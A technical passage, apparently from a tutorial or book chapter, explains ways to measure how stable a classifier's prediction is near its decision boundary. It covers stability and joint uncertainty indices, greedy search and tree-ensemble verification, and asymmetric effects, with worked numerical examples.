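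Unlike the index, the distance does not depend on a stability range. If the distance is 0.25, every range with a half-width above 0.25 contains a flip and no narrower range does. The distance does depend on the feature's units, so comparing features requires a common scale, such as standard deviations. It also depends on the threshold, which the index does not use.

Hazard and colleagues extend the idea to numeric predictions, which have no class to flip. They look for the smallest change in a feature that moves the prediction by more than its mean absolute error. That error is a natural threshold for a change large enough to matter, provided someone has measured it.

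The flipped share is the proportion of the stability range in which the class differs from the case's own. For x1 within 0.5 of the case, the class is negative from −0.5 to −0.25, which is a quarter of the range. If a curve only rises or only falls, the share is

flipped share = (w − d) / 2w

where w is the half-width and d the distance to the flip, as long as w exceeds d. The table shows how the index and the share change with the width in the worked model.

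| Half-width | Stability index | Flipped share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0% |
| 0.16 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 38% |

The index falls from the start, while the share stays at zero until the range reaches the boundary. The share then rises towards 50%. It cannot exceed 50% for a curve of this kind, because every value on the other side of the case keeps its class. A share above 50% therefore means that the curve bends back or that the case sits in a narrow strip between two boundaries.

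Treating every value in the range as equally likely is a convention. If x1 instead has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a different class is 31%. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) applies the same idea to all features at once, defining average-case robustness as the probability that a model's prediction stays the same in a region around a point. Researchers studying adversarial robustness instead look for a single input in the region that changes the prediction.

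### Worst cases and averages

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures the stability of explanations that consist of selected parts of an image or text. They hide everything outside the selection, then reveal a few more parts and check whether the predicted class changes. An explanation is "hard stable" up to a number r if revealing any set of up to r more parts leaves the class unchanged, so a single set that changes the class is enough to make it fail. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate, the share of those sets that leave the class unchanged.

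In one of their examples, an image classifier recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts that LIME had selected, but revealing three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef". One such combination is enough to rule out hard stability at three parts, even if nearly all the others leave the prediction unchanged and the stability rate is therefore close to 1.

Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by random sampling. To have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, their formula requires

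N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random draws. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, N is 738. If every draw leaves the class unchanged, 59 draws are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that at most 5% of the possible changes would flip it. The researchers describe this as certifying hard stability, but it is a weaker result, because up to 5% of the changes could still flip the class.

In the worked model, such a test can miss a flip. If x1 varies by up to 0.26, the class changes only in the last 0.01 of the range, so the flipped share is 1.9%. With 59 random draws from this range, there is a 32% chance of seeing no flip. A fine grid always finds it, so sampling is worthwhile only when several features vary together and there are too many combinations to list.

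Averages can also describe the probability itself. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a textbook chapter that calls ICE curves ceteris-paribus profiles, averages the absolute difference between the curve and the case's own prediction. For x1 within 0.5 of (0, 0), this average is 0.184, while the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.684. The average and the gap can differ much more. A curve that stays at 0.9 except for a dip to 0.2 over 2% of the range has a stability index of 0.30, the same as a curve that spends half the range at 0.2. The average difference is 0.014 for the curve with the brief dip and 0.35 for the other.

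When a tree model is fitted to little data, a narrow dip may come from a handful of unusual training cases. The index gives this dip full weight, while the average gives it almost none. Whether the dip matters depends on the application. A bank needs the worst case if it wants to know whether a small recording error could ever reverse a refusal, and the rate if it wants to know how often this would happen.

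The average also distorts a feature's effect, as the chapter's *Titanic* example shows. A random forest gave Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, a survival probability of 0.246. The average difference for gender was 0.337. One of gender's two values is Henry's own and contributes zero, so changing his gender actually had twice that effect, 0.674, and the stability index would be 0.33. The average for a binary feature cannot exceed half the effect of changing it, which puts binary features at a disadvantage in a ranking.

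The weighting can also change a feature's rank. For Henry, the number of siblings and spouses on board ranked higher when all its values counted equally than when they were weighted by frequency, because most passengers had none and a few had many. The chapter advises always showing the curves next to the averages, and the same advice applies to the stability index.

For x1 within 0.5 of the case (0, 0), the summaries compare as follows.

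| | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Gap of 0.684, index of 0.316 | Changes once x1 falls by more than 0.25 |
| Average over the range | Differs by 0.184 | Differs in 25% of the range |

### How straight the change is

None of these summaries shows whether the probability changes gradually or all at once. When x1 falls by 0.5 in the worked model, half the step produces half the effect (−0.231 of −0.462). When x1 rises by 0.5, half the step already produces about two thirds (+0.150 of +0.222). A non-linearity measure, which Löwe and colleagues include in their software, gives a number for how safely an analyst can interpolate in this way:

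NLM = 1 − I / II

I = ∫ (f(t) − s(t))² dt

II = ∫ (f(t) − m)² dt

Both integrals run from t = 0 to t = 1, where t is the fraction of the step completed and f(t) is the model's prediction at that point. The secant s(t) is the straight line from the prediction at the start of the step to the prediction at the end, and m is the average prediction over the step. I is the squared deviation of the prediction from the secant, and II is its squared deviation from m.

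The measure works like the coefficient of determination, R², in regression. It equals 1 if the curve is a straight line, and 0 if the secant fits the curve only as well as the mean does. It is negative if the secant fits worse, and it has no lower limit. For the worked model, it is 0.999 for the decrease of 0.5 and 0.80 for the increase.

Only the decrease crosses the decision boundary, but it is closer to a straight line than the increase. It runs from z = 1 to z = −1, where the logistic curve is steep but almost straight, while the increase runs into the part where the curve flattens. In a smooth model, then, an index value close to 1 is not evidence that a step stays clear of the boundary.

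Tree models behave differently because their predictions jump. Suppose the prediction makes a single jump after a fraction c of the step and is constant before and after it. The height of the jump cancels out, so it can be set to 1, and the secant is then simply t. The two integrals become

I = (c³ + (1 − c)³) / 3

II = c(1 − c)

and the measure simplifies to

NLM = 2 − 1 / (3c(1 − c))

The measure is 0.67 for a jump halfway along the step, about −1.70 for a jump a tenth of the way along, and about −5.02 for one a twentieth of the way along. It is negative whenever the jump lies in the first or last 21% of the step.

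An early jump scores so badly because the curve spends nearly the whole step at its final level. The mean is close to that level, while the secant approaches it only gradually. For a jump halfway through the step, the secant is right on average, and the score is 0.67, the highest that a single jump can get. A jump is as abrupt as a change can be, so a moderately high score does not mean that the change is gradual.

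If the jump crosses the decision threshold, the boundary lies at the jump. A strongly negative value then means that the boundary is near one end of the step, but not which end, because c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 give the same value. The distance to the flip distinguishes the two cases, since the decision reverses after a tenth of the step when c = 0.1 and after nine tenths when c = 0.9.

The measure also does not depend on the threshold. A jump from 0.6 to 0.9 scores the same as a jump from 0.3 to 0.6 at the same point in the step, though with a threshold of 0.5 only the second changes the class. When there is more than one jump, the formula no longer gives the position. For example, when x1 falls by 0.4, the rounded version of the worked model jumps a quarter and three quarters of the way through the step, and scores 0.83.

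The measure is most useful for a step that crosses the boundary and comes back, which can leave a feature effect of zero. The secant is then a flat line at the starting level. If the prediction is at a different level for 20% of the step, the measure is −0.25. A feature effect of zero with a negative score therefore means that the prediction changed during the step. If the prediction never changes, as for F1 at TP0, II is zero and the measure is undefined, so an analyst should check for a flat curve first.

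Löwe and colleagues computed the measure for their forest that predicts bicycle rentals, raising the temperature by 5 °C and lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points together. The average over all days was 0.36, and they concluded that the secant is generally a poor description of these effects. Such an average is hard to interpret because the measure has no lower limit. If nine steps score 0.9 and the prediction in one other step jumps a twentieth of the way along, that step scores about −5 and the average is 0.31, even though the other nine are nearly straight. Löwe and colleagues treat an effect that scores at least 0.9 as almost fully described by the secant, and the share of steps that reach this level would be 90% in this example.

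## Letting the other features vary too

Suppose each feature of the worked model could be wrong by up to 0.2. Lowering x1 by 0.2 reduces the probability for the case (0, 0) from 0.731 to 0.550, and lowering x2 by 0.2 instead reduces it to 0.599. Neither ICE curve crosses the threshold of 0.5 within this range. But lowering both features by 0.2 reduces the probability to 0.401, which changes the class.

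### Boundaries that one-feature curves miss

An ICE curve keeps all other features at the case's own values, so it finds the boundary only if changing that one feature is enough to reach it. If every feature may move by a stated amount, the allowed inputs form a box around the case. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out that moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the faces of this box but never its corners. The points reached all lie within the largest sphere that fits in the box, which fills about half of the box in three dimensions and a quarter of one percent in ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls this share a very generous upper bound on how much of the box is explored, because the points form only a cross inside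 the sphere.

Changing one input at a time is still the simplest and most common kind of sensitivity analysis, according to the review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026). Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that this method has an advantage, because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed.

A combined change can cross the boundary without any interaction between the features. Two features interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the worked model, the two decreases of 0.2 lower the log-odds by 0.8 and 0.6 separately and by exactly 1.4 together, so the features do not interact on that scale. They do interact slightly on the probability scale. Scholbeck and colleagues extend the forward marginal effect to several features changed at once, and here the joint effect is −0.330, while the separate effects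 add up to −0.314. That sum alone would lower the probability to 0.417, which is already past the boundary, so the crossing does not depend on the interaction.

One-feature curves can be much more misleading when features interact strongly. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example with a disease and two medical tests. Raising the probability of a positive result on either test alone barely changed the probability of disease, but raising both increased it steeply.

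Comparing the ICE curves of many cases can reveal that the feature interacts with others. Goldstein and colleagues explain that the curves are parallel if the feature's effect adds to the effects of the other features, and differ in shape if it does not. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) turns these differences into a measure of interaction strength, but the measure doesn't show which other features are responsible.

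### How MUCE searches

Ruiz-España and colleagues developed Multivariate Conditional Expectation (MUCE) to find combined changes around a single case. In one of their artificial examples, neither feature can change the class alone, but the two together can. For a chosen feature of interest, the method works as follows:

1. Hold the feature of interest at the case's own value. For each of the other features, make one copy of the case with that feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
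2. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the highest prediction. Repeat from there, usually for five rounds in total.
3. Move the feature of interest by one step, leave the other features where the search has taken them, and search again, usually for one round.
4. Continue to the end of the stability range, then do the same in the other direction. Repeat the whole procedure for the lowest prediction.

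Each feature stays within its own stability range. The method plots two curves against the feature of interest, showing the highest and lowest predictions found. It also keeps the inputs that produced those predictions, so an analyst can see which changes were involved.

This kind of search is called hill climbing. It is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time without looking further ahead. It is much faster than trying every combination, which would take 9.8 million runs of the model for ten features with five values each. One round of hill climbing takes 18 runs, two for each of the nine other features, and a complete search for one feature of interest takes a few hundred.

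The published description sets the step to the half-width of the stability range divided by N, but takes only N/2 steps in each direction, which would stop halfway to each end. The calculation below divides the half-width by N/2 instead, so the steps span the whole range.

### The joint uncertainty index

The joint uncertainty index is the average gap between the two curves:

joint uncertainty index = sum of (highest prediction − lowest prediction) / (N + 1)

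The sum covers N + 1 values of the feature of interest: the case's own value, N/2 values below it and N/2 above it.

The worked model needs no search, because its probability always rises with x2. If x2 can vary by up to 0.5 in either direction, the lowest and highest predictions are at x2 = −0.5 and x2 = 0.5. The table uses N = 4.

| x1 | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
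| −0.5 | 0.076 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| −0.25 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.924 | 0.547 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.971 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.989 | 0.171 |

The joint index for x1 is the average gap, 0.450. The gap is widest at x1 = −0.25, where the case would be on the boundary if x2 stayed at 0. In the last two rows, both predictions are above 0.5, so no allowed value of x2 can change the class. Readers can't tell this from the index alone, so an analyst should report the two curves with it.

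Ruiz-España and colleagues' printed formula adds N + 1 gaps but divides by N. In this example it gives 0.562 instead of 0.450. If every gap were 1, it would give 1.25, but an average difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. Their published results appear to come from a true average, because in one case the overall index is larger than the mean of its one-sided versions for increases and decreases, which the printed formulas can't produce.

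The error shrinks as N grows, but N also affects the true average. With five values, the two ends of the range get two fifths of the weight in the average. With a very fine grid they get almost none, and the index for x1 rises from 0.450 to 0.479. Comparisons of joint indices should therefore use the same N.

### What a feature's joint index measures

When x1 can also vary by up to 0.5, the joint index for x2 is 0.618. This is higher than the 0.450 for x1, although x1 has the larger effect on the prediction. The stability indices are 0.316 for x1 and 0.453 for x2, so x1 is less stable.

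The order of x1 and x2 reverses because the gap for each comes entirely from moving the other. A feature's joint index measures how much the *other* features can still change the prediction once that feature is fixed at a given value. The most influential feature can therefore have the lowest joint index, because the others can change the prediction least once it is fixed.

An extreme example comes from the artificial data with three features, F1, F2 and F3, where the negative class lies inside an ellipsoid and the positive class outside it. The researchers examined TP4, a point near the ellipsoid's surface that the model classified as positive.

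| Feature | Stability index | Joint uncertainty index |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| F2 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| F3 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

F2 is the only feature that matters here, so reading the last column as uncertainty about each feature would wrongly suggest that F2 is the safe one. A stability index of 0.53 means that F2 can change the probability by 0.47 on its own, and 0.47 is also the joint index of F1 and F3. F2's joint index is zero because it compares predictions only at the same value of F2, and with F2 fixed at any value in its range, the other two features cannot change the prediction.

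Ruiz-España and colleagues correctly take this result to mean that F2 has to change for the prediction to change. Their name for the index, "uncertainty", makes it easy to misread as showing whether the prediction is right, which neither index does. If the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, TP4 lies just inside its surface, where the true class is negative.

The housing district from the earlier sections shows the same pattern in real data.

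| Feature | Stability index | Joint uncertainty index |
|---|---|---|
| House age | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Average rooms | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Average bedrooms | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Average household size | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Population (high or low) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Geographic quadrant | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Income group | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Average bedrooms has no effect on this prediction within its range, yet its joint index is 0.87. Income has the largest effect and the lowest joint index. The five values of 0.87 mostly reflect the same two features, the income group and the quadrant, which can move much further than the numeric features. With narrower limits on income, all five values would probably fall.

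The 0.23 for income averages gaps of very different sizes. At the district's own income, changing the quadrant alone moves the probability by 0.45, so the gap there should be at least that large. The gaps at the other four income levels must then average less than 0.2. When a district's income group is known for certain, the relevant figure is the gap at that income, and the average makes the prediction look steadier than it is.

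A low joint index is therefore closer to a sign of importance than of confidence. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that fixing them keeps the class the same however the other features vary within a small neighbourhood. F2 alone is such a set at TP4. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to grade explanations. It fixes the features that an explanation ranks as important and measures how far the remaining features have to move to change the class. An explanation is better if they have to move further.

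The index is easier to read when converted to the share of the total gap that fixing a feature removes, because the more influential feature then has the higher score. If x1 and x2 can both vary by 0.5, the worked model's probability runs from 0.076 to 0.989, a total gap of 0.913. Fixing x1 leaves an average gap of 0.450, so it removes 51% of the total, while fixing x2 removes 32%. Saltelli and colleagues describe a similar measure for variance, the correlation ratio, which is the expected share of the output's variance that would disappear if one input were fixed.

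If the total gap for the housing district is about 0.87, fixing income removes 74% of it and fixing the quadrant removes only 8%. The quadrant's share is low, even though the quadrant alone can change the predicted class, because income alone can produce most of the gap. The stability index measures the effect a feature can have on its own, while the share removed measures how much the gap would shrink if the feature were known exactly.

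### Where the greedy search fails

In one of the published plots, the curve of "maximum" predictions runs close to the minimum curve and below the ICE curve. A true maximum cannot fall below the ICE curve, because the combinations it is supposed to cover include leaving the other features unchanged, as the ICE curve does.

Ruiz-España and colleagues attribute the error to ties. Neighbouring inputs in a tree model often have the same prediction, and the search may drift to any of them. When the feature of interest then changes, the search continues from that input instead of from the case's own values. If that input is now on the wrong side of the boundary, a single round may not be enough to get back. The gap then comes out too small, and the index overstates the prediction's certainty.

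Flat regions can also stop the search in its first round, because the published procedure ends the rounds at a given value as soon as a round brings no improvement. Suppose a tree model imitates the worked model but rounds x2 to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The search holds x1 at 0 and moves x2 in increments of 0.05, within 0.4 of zero. Both neighbours of x2 = 0 have the same prediction as the case, so the search stops after one round and reports a gap of zero, although the true gap is 0.45.

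An interaction between features can cause the same failure in any kind of model. The search changes only one of the other features in each round. If the prediction moves only when two of them change together, changing either one first brings no gain, so the search never goes on to change the second. MUCE was meant to find combined effects, but it finds them reliably only when each change towards them already has some effect, or when the feature of interest is one of the two.

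Ties can also add irrelevant changes to the result. At TP4, raising F2 by 0.20 is enough to reach the lowest prediction. With F2 as the feature of interest, the search returned an input that also had F3 raised by 0.38, though F3 has no effect there. Before presenting such an input as a way to change the decision, an analyst should reset each changed feature in turn and keep the reset if the prediction stays the same. Refaeli and colleagues warn that the result of removing features one by one can depend strongly on the order, so it is worth trying more than one order.

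### Checking the search

The check that needs the least computation is to include the ICE curve in the search. At each value of the feature of interest, the analyst also runs the model with the other features held at the case's own values, and treats the result as a candidate for both the maximum and the minimum. This adds one model run per value and rules out the error in the published plot.

Another check is to restart the search from several random points in the box and keep the most extreme predictions. This helps when the search gets stuck on a flat region or small peak. Running the model on random points drawn from the whole box is also a useful comparison, because it doesn't depend on improving the result step by step. If the random points produce a wider gap than the search did, the search has failed to find the extremes.

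All these methods can underestimate the gap but not overestimate it, because every prediction they use comes from an allowed input. To know how much they might be missing, the analyst also needs an upper bound on the gap.

Such a limit is easy to compute for tree models. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a method that goes through each tree's leaves, the end points that store its predictions, only once. Adding up the highest leaf value from every tree gives an upper limit on the model's output, and adding up the lowest values gives a lower limit. Counting only the leaves that inputs in the box can reach makes the limits tighter. For boosted trees, these sums are usually log-odds, which the logistic function converts into probabilities.

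The limits may still be too wide, because the highest leaves of two trees may require different values of the same feature. Refaeli and colleagues give a small example of this problem for a neural network built from separate components, two of which share a feature. Those two components sum to 1 for either of the feature's two values. Choosing the worst value separately for each component gives a sum of −4, which no input could produce.

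An exact answer is possible when the number of combinations is small. A tree model's prediction changes only at its cuts, so running the model once in each region between cuts covers every input in the box. If six features each have five cuts within their ranges, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 regions, which a computer can check quickly, but with 20 such features there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. In the housing example, the income group, quadrant and population feature have only 40 combinations. Running the model on all 40 with the numeric features unchanged would test most of what the search found.

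For larger models, the difficulty depends on the number of trees and features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that for a single tree, finding the smallest change that reverses the class takes time proportional to the tree's size. With many trees the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though it is manageable when there are few features. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine the related task of checking whether fixing a set of features settles the class. This is easy for one tree or a few, but hard for large ensembles even if every tree is tiny.

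These results concern the worst case, and good software often does better. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents VERITAS, a program that finds the highest or lowest output of a tree ensemble within a box. It chooses one leaf per tree, accepts only leaves that a single input could reach together, and explores the most promising combinations first. If it stops early, it still returns lower and upper limits for the answer. Running it with the feature of interest fixed at each grid value would replace hill climbing.

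In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of the whole input space where changing a chosen set of features can shift the output by more than a stated amount. Their program gives an approximate count with a guaranteed limit on its error, and they tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees. We could use such a count to check whether a wide gap is limited to one case or common throughout the model.

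### Why the gap grows with the number of features

Letting one more feature vary can't lower the highest prediction or raise the lowest, because that feature could still keep its original value. The exact gap therefore grows or stays the same. If many features have small effects, letting them all vary can widen the gap from almost 0 to almost 1.

Suppose the worked model has several other features in place of x2, each with a coefficient of 0.5 and a value of 0 that can move by 0.5 in either direction. With x1 fixed at 0, each can shift the log-odds by at most 0.25. The third column of the table shows the gap that hill climbing finds in five rounds if each round moves one feature by 0.25. The last column shows how often the class changes if the values of all the other features are drawn uniformly at random from their ranges.

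| Other features | Exact gap | Gap after five rounds | Random inputs that change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.467 | 0.243 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.788 | 0.243 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.980 | 0.243 | 6.1% |

The exact gap grows quickly because the most extreme input moves every feature in its worst direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give this explanation for why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier fail. In a logistic model, the worst input is a corner of the box, and the shift in the log-odds grows in proportion to the number of features if the average size of their coefficients stays the same. The logistic model they trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens was wrong on 1.6% of test images. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, it was wrong on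 99%.

The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) identifies this as the main difference between random noise and deliberately chosen changes, whose effects add up across the inputs. In the example above, the random shift in the log-odds grows only with the square root of the number of features, so random sampling becomes a weaker check as features are added. With 20 other features, a thousand random inputs would typically produce a gap of about 0.7, compared with the true 0.98.

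Hill climbing with the usual settings falls even further short of the exact gap. Reaching a corner with 20 other features takes 40 moves of this size, but five rounds allow only five moves. As the number of other features rises from 5 to 20, the exact gap roughly doubles while the reported gap does not change, so published indices may not show the growth. The search was easier in the housing example because the two influential features could reach any of their values in a few moves. A model with many weak numeric features needs more rounds, ideally enough for every feature to reach the end of its range.

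Experiments with images suggest that the growth also occurs beyond simple formulas. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to several resolutions and trained various neural networks on them. The higher the resolution, the smaller the distortion needed to change the predicted class. They could not determine whether this comes mainly from the data's geometry or the networks' design. A table with eight columns has far fewer features than an image with thousands of pixels, but the calculation above shows that ten or twenty features can already be enough.

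A joint index of 0.8 from a model with 20 features is therefore not comparable with one of 0.4 from a model with five. The gap may be wider only because the search had more features to move. The index also describes extremes. With 10 other features in the example, the gap is 0.788, but 98.7% of random inputs leave the class unchanged. Many of the corners may also be combinations that no real case would have.

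An analyst can keep the gap meaningful by varying only the features whose values are in doubt. If an applicant's age and number of past loans come from reliable records and only the income is an estimate, letting all three vary would wrongly treat the recorded values as uncertain.

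## Why effects differ on the two sides of a boundary

Physicists often quote two errors for one result. The ATLAS experiment at CERN, for example, gives the width of the Higgs boson as 4.5 MeV, with an error of 3.3 upwards and 2.5 downwards. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (2024), in *Asymmetric Errors*, explain that one common source of such pairs is shifting an uncertain parameter up and down by the same amount and finding that the result moves by unequal amounts. They measure the imbalance as

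A = (σ⁺ − σ⁻) / (σ⁺ + σ⁻)

where σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the sizes of the upward and downward shifts in the result. A is 0 if the shifts are equal and 1 or −1 if one of them is zero. In the worked model, raising x1 by 0.5 from the case (0, 0) adds 0.222 to the probability and lowering it by 0.5 removes 0.462, so A is −0.35.

Barlow (2003) points out in *Asymmetric Systematic Errors* that unequal shifts are a sign that the result does not depend linearly on the parameter. Near a decision boundary, this nonlinearity has at least six possible causes. Some lie in the probability scale, some in the model and some in the training data, so they call for different responses.

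### The probability curve flattens

Both steps in the worked model change the log-odds by exactly 2. The effects on the probability differ because a probability of 0.731 can rise by at most 0.269 but can fall by 0.731. For any model whose log-odds are linear in the feature, the imbalance depends only on the case's probability p and on d, the size of the step in log-odds:

A = −(2p − 1) · tanh(d/2)

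The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows. At (0, 0), 2p − 1 is 0.462 and tanh(1) is 0.762, which gives the −0.35 above.

With a threshold of 0.5, a case on the boundary has 2p − 1 = 0, so the effects in the two directions are equal in size (±0.381 for a step of 0.5). The imbalance grows with distance from the boundary. At (1, 0), where p = 0.993, the same steps change the probability by +0.006 and −0.041, so the decrease is about seven times the increase. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term "saturation" for a local slope near zero in a model that is still sensitive to the feature in a broader sense. This happens at (1, 0), where the slope is only 0.027 but lowering x1 by 1.5 would reduce the probability from 0.993 to 0.269.

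### The steepest point need not be 0.5

The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, but other curves are not. One alternative is the complementary log-log curve:

p = 1 − exp(−exp(z))

The complementary log-log curve is steepest at z = 0, where p = 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, so the steepest part is above a case at 0.5. Brathwaite and Walker (2016) illustrate this in *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* with equal steps up and down in z from a probability of 0.5. On the logistic curve, the probability changes by 0.30 either way, but on the complementary log-log curve it rises by 0.43 or falls by 0.34.

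Some researchers became interested in asymmetric probability curves because of rare choices, such as cycling to work, where the probability might fall below 0.5 faster than it rises above it. They caution that a rare class does not by itself imply an asymmetric curve.

An analyst can estimate the steepest point from the data. The manual entry for *scobit*, a command in the statistics program Stata, describes a logistic curve with an extra parameter α, which puts the steepest point at a probability of 1 − (α/(1 + α))^α. This probability is 0.5 when α = 1, which gives the ordinary logistic curve, and can be anywhere between 0 and 0.63 for other values. But the data may not be enough to estimate α precisely. In the manual's example with 74 cars, the estimate of 0.64 for α puts the steepest point at about 0.45, but a test against the ordinary logistic curve gives a p-value of 0.92, so there is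 no evidence that the extra parameter is needed.

### The boundary is within reach on one side only

Ruiz-España and colleagues examined TP1, a point in their cross-shaped data that lies just inside an edge of the positive class. A small increase in F1 moves the point into the negative class, while a small decrease leaves its probability unchanged. The stability index for F1 is 0.34, so the probability varies by 0.66 within the range, and all of that variation comes from the increase. The index would be 0.34 for increases and 1.00 for decreases if it were computed separately for each direction.

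The worked model also has a boundary on only one side of the point, but its probability changes in both directions because the log-odds have the same slope everywhere. The predicted class can therefore change in only one direction even when the feature's effects on the log-odds are equally large in both. The model at TP1, by contrast, is flat inside the class and drops at its edge.

The simplest check is to find the smallest increase and the smallest decrease in the feature that change the predicted class. At (0, 0), decreasing x1 by 0.25 changes the class, but no increase does.

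### Tree models change in steps

In the version of the worked model that rounds x1 to the nearest multiple of 0.2, every case with x1 between −0.1 and 0.1 has the same predicted probability. For a case at x1 = 0.08, an increase of 0.05 crosses the edge at 0.1 and raises the probability by 0.127, while a decrease of 0.05 has no effect. For a case at x1 = −0.08, the same increase has no effect and the same decrease lowers the probability by 0.181. The two cases are almost identical, but one appears sensitive only to increases in x1 and the other only to decreases.

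This imbalance depends on the exact starting point, so an analyst can test for it by repeating the calculation from a few nearby values. If the more sensitive side keeps changing, the tree's edges are causing the imbalance. A longer step can also reduce it. With a step of 0.4, both cases change by 1.6 in log-odds in each direction, because 0.4 is a multiple of the distance between edges. Real trees have irregularly spaced edges, so no step size removes the imbalance completely.

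With many cases, the analyst can count how many predictions change when the feature increases and how many change when it decreases. Scholbeck and colleagues similarly note that the spread of the effects across cases can indicate what fraction of the steps crossed a jump in the prediction.

### Data are dense on one side and sparse on the other

A decision tree puts its cut midway between the nearest training points of the two classes, so a gap in the data can move the cut away from the true boundary.

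Suppose a case sits in the middle of a strip of positive cases whose true edges are 0.30 away on both sides. A tree predicts a probability of 0.9 inside its estimate of the strip and 0.1 outside. Below the case, the last positive training point is 0.28 away and the first negative one is 0.32 away, so the tree cuts halfway between them, at 0.30. Above the case, positive points are scarce, and the last one is only 0.10 away. The first negative one is again 0.32 away, so the tree cuts at 0.21. An increase of 0.25 therefore lowers the predicted probability to 0.1 and a decrease of 0.25 has no effect, although neither step changes the true class.

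Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, work out how far the cut moves on average. Their setting has a single feature between 0 and 1 and a true boundary at t, with negative cases spread evenly below it and positive cases spread evenly above it. With n training points, k of them positive, their result amounts to an average shift of

½ · [(1 − t)/(k + 1) − t/(n − k + 1)]

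A positive value means the cut moves up into the positive region. With t = 0.5 and 5 positive points out of 100, the shift is 0.039. With 50 positive and 50 negative points, the shift is zero.

The two fractions are the average gaps between the boundary and the nearest point on each side, so they depend on the density of points rather than their number. If t is 0.99, the 5 positive points lie in the last hundredth of the scale, and the cut moves slightly the other way, into the region of the 95 negative points.

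TP0, the point near the edge of the cross from the earlier sections, has an error in the same direction, since its probability drops sharply only on the sparse side. The model there combines many trees, so the formula does not predict the size of the error. The pattern is milder at TP1, where raising F2 moves the point into a less populated area without leaving the positive class. Its probability drops slightly, giving a stability index of 0.84.

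Before concluding that a feature matters more in one direction, an analyst should count the training points on each side of the case within the stability range. If one side has very few, the difference in effect may be an artifact of the sample, which the ICE curve alone cannot show.

### Two features have to change together

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 if x1 is above 0.2 and x2 is below −0.2, and 0.9 everywhere else. From (0, 0), changing either feature alone has no effect on the probability. But if x2 can also vary, raising x1 above 0.2 lets the predicted class change when x2 falls below −0.2, while lowering x1 does not.

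One-sided indices can detect this. Ruiz-España and colleagues split the joint uncertainty index into one for increases, which covers the case's own value of the feature and those above it, and one for decreases, which covers the case's own value and those below it. If x1 and x2 can each vary by 0.5, with five values of x1, the two-feature example scores 0.53 for increases in x1 and 0 for decreases.

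In the worked model, the joint gaps average 0.576 for decreases in x1 and 0.355 for increases, over three grid points each. The printed formulas would give 0.864 and 0.533 because they have the same counting error as the formula for the whole range.

Both one-sided indices include the gap at the case's own value, which makes them look more alike. Without it, they would be 0.591 and 0.260. Because both include this gap, their average is 0.466, while the whole-range index is 0.450.

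The published example is TP3, a point near a corner of the cross. Changing either feature alone cannot change the point's class. The search found its lowest prediction by raising F1 by 0.22 and lowering F2 by 0.19.

| Index | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Joint index, whole range | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Joint index, decreases only | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Joint index, increases only | 0.62 | 0.02 |

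The whole-range index is the same for both features, so it does not show that F1 matters when it rises and F2 when it falls. The one-sided indices identify the correct corner.

The two one-sided indices average about 0.31 for each feature, but the published whole-range index is 0.38. Under the printed formulas, the whole-range index can never exceed the average of the two one-sided indices, so the published values are inconsistent with those formulas.

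The average gap of 0.02 for increases in F2 is also somewhat doubtful. The greedy search missed the maximum in the published plot for F2, as described in the previous section. The curves of highest and lowest predictions must be far apart for decreases, where the average gap is 0.60, so the search probably failed for increases. If so, 0.02 is too low, and part of the imbalance comes from the search.

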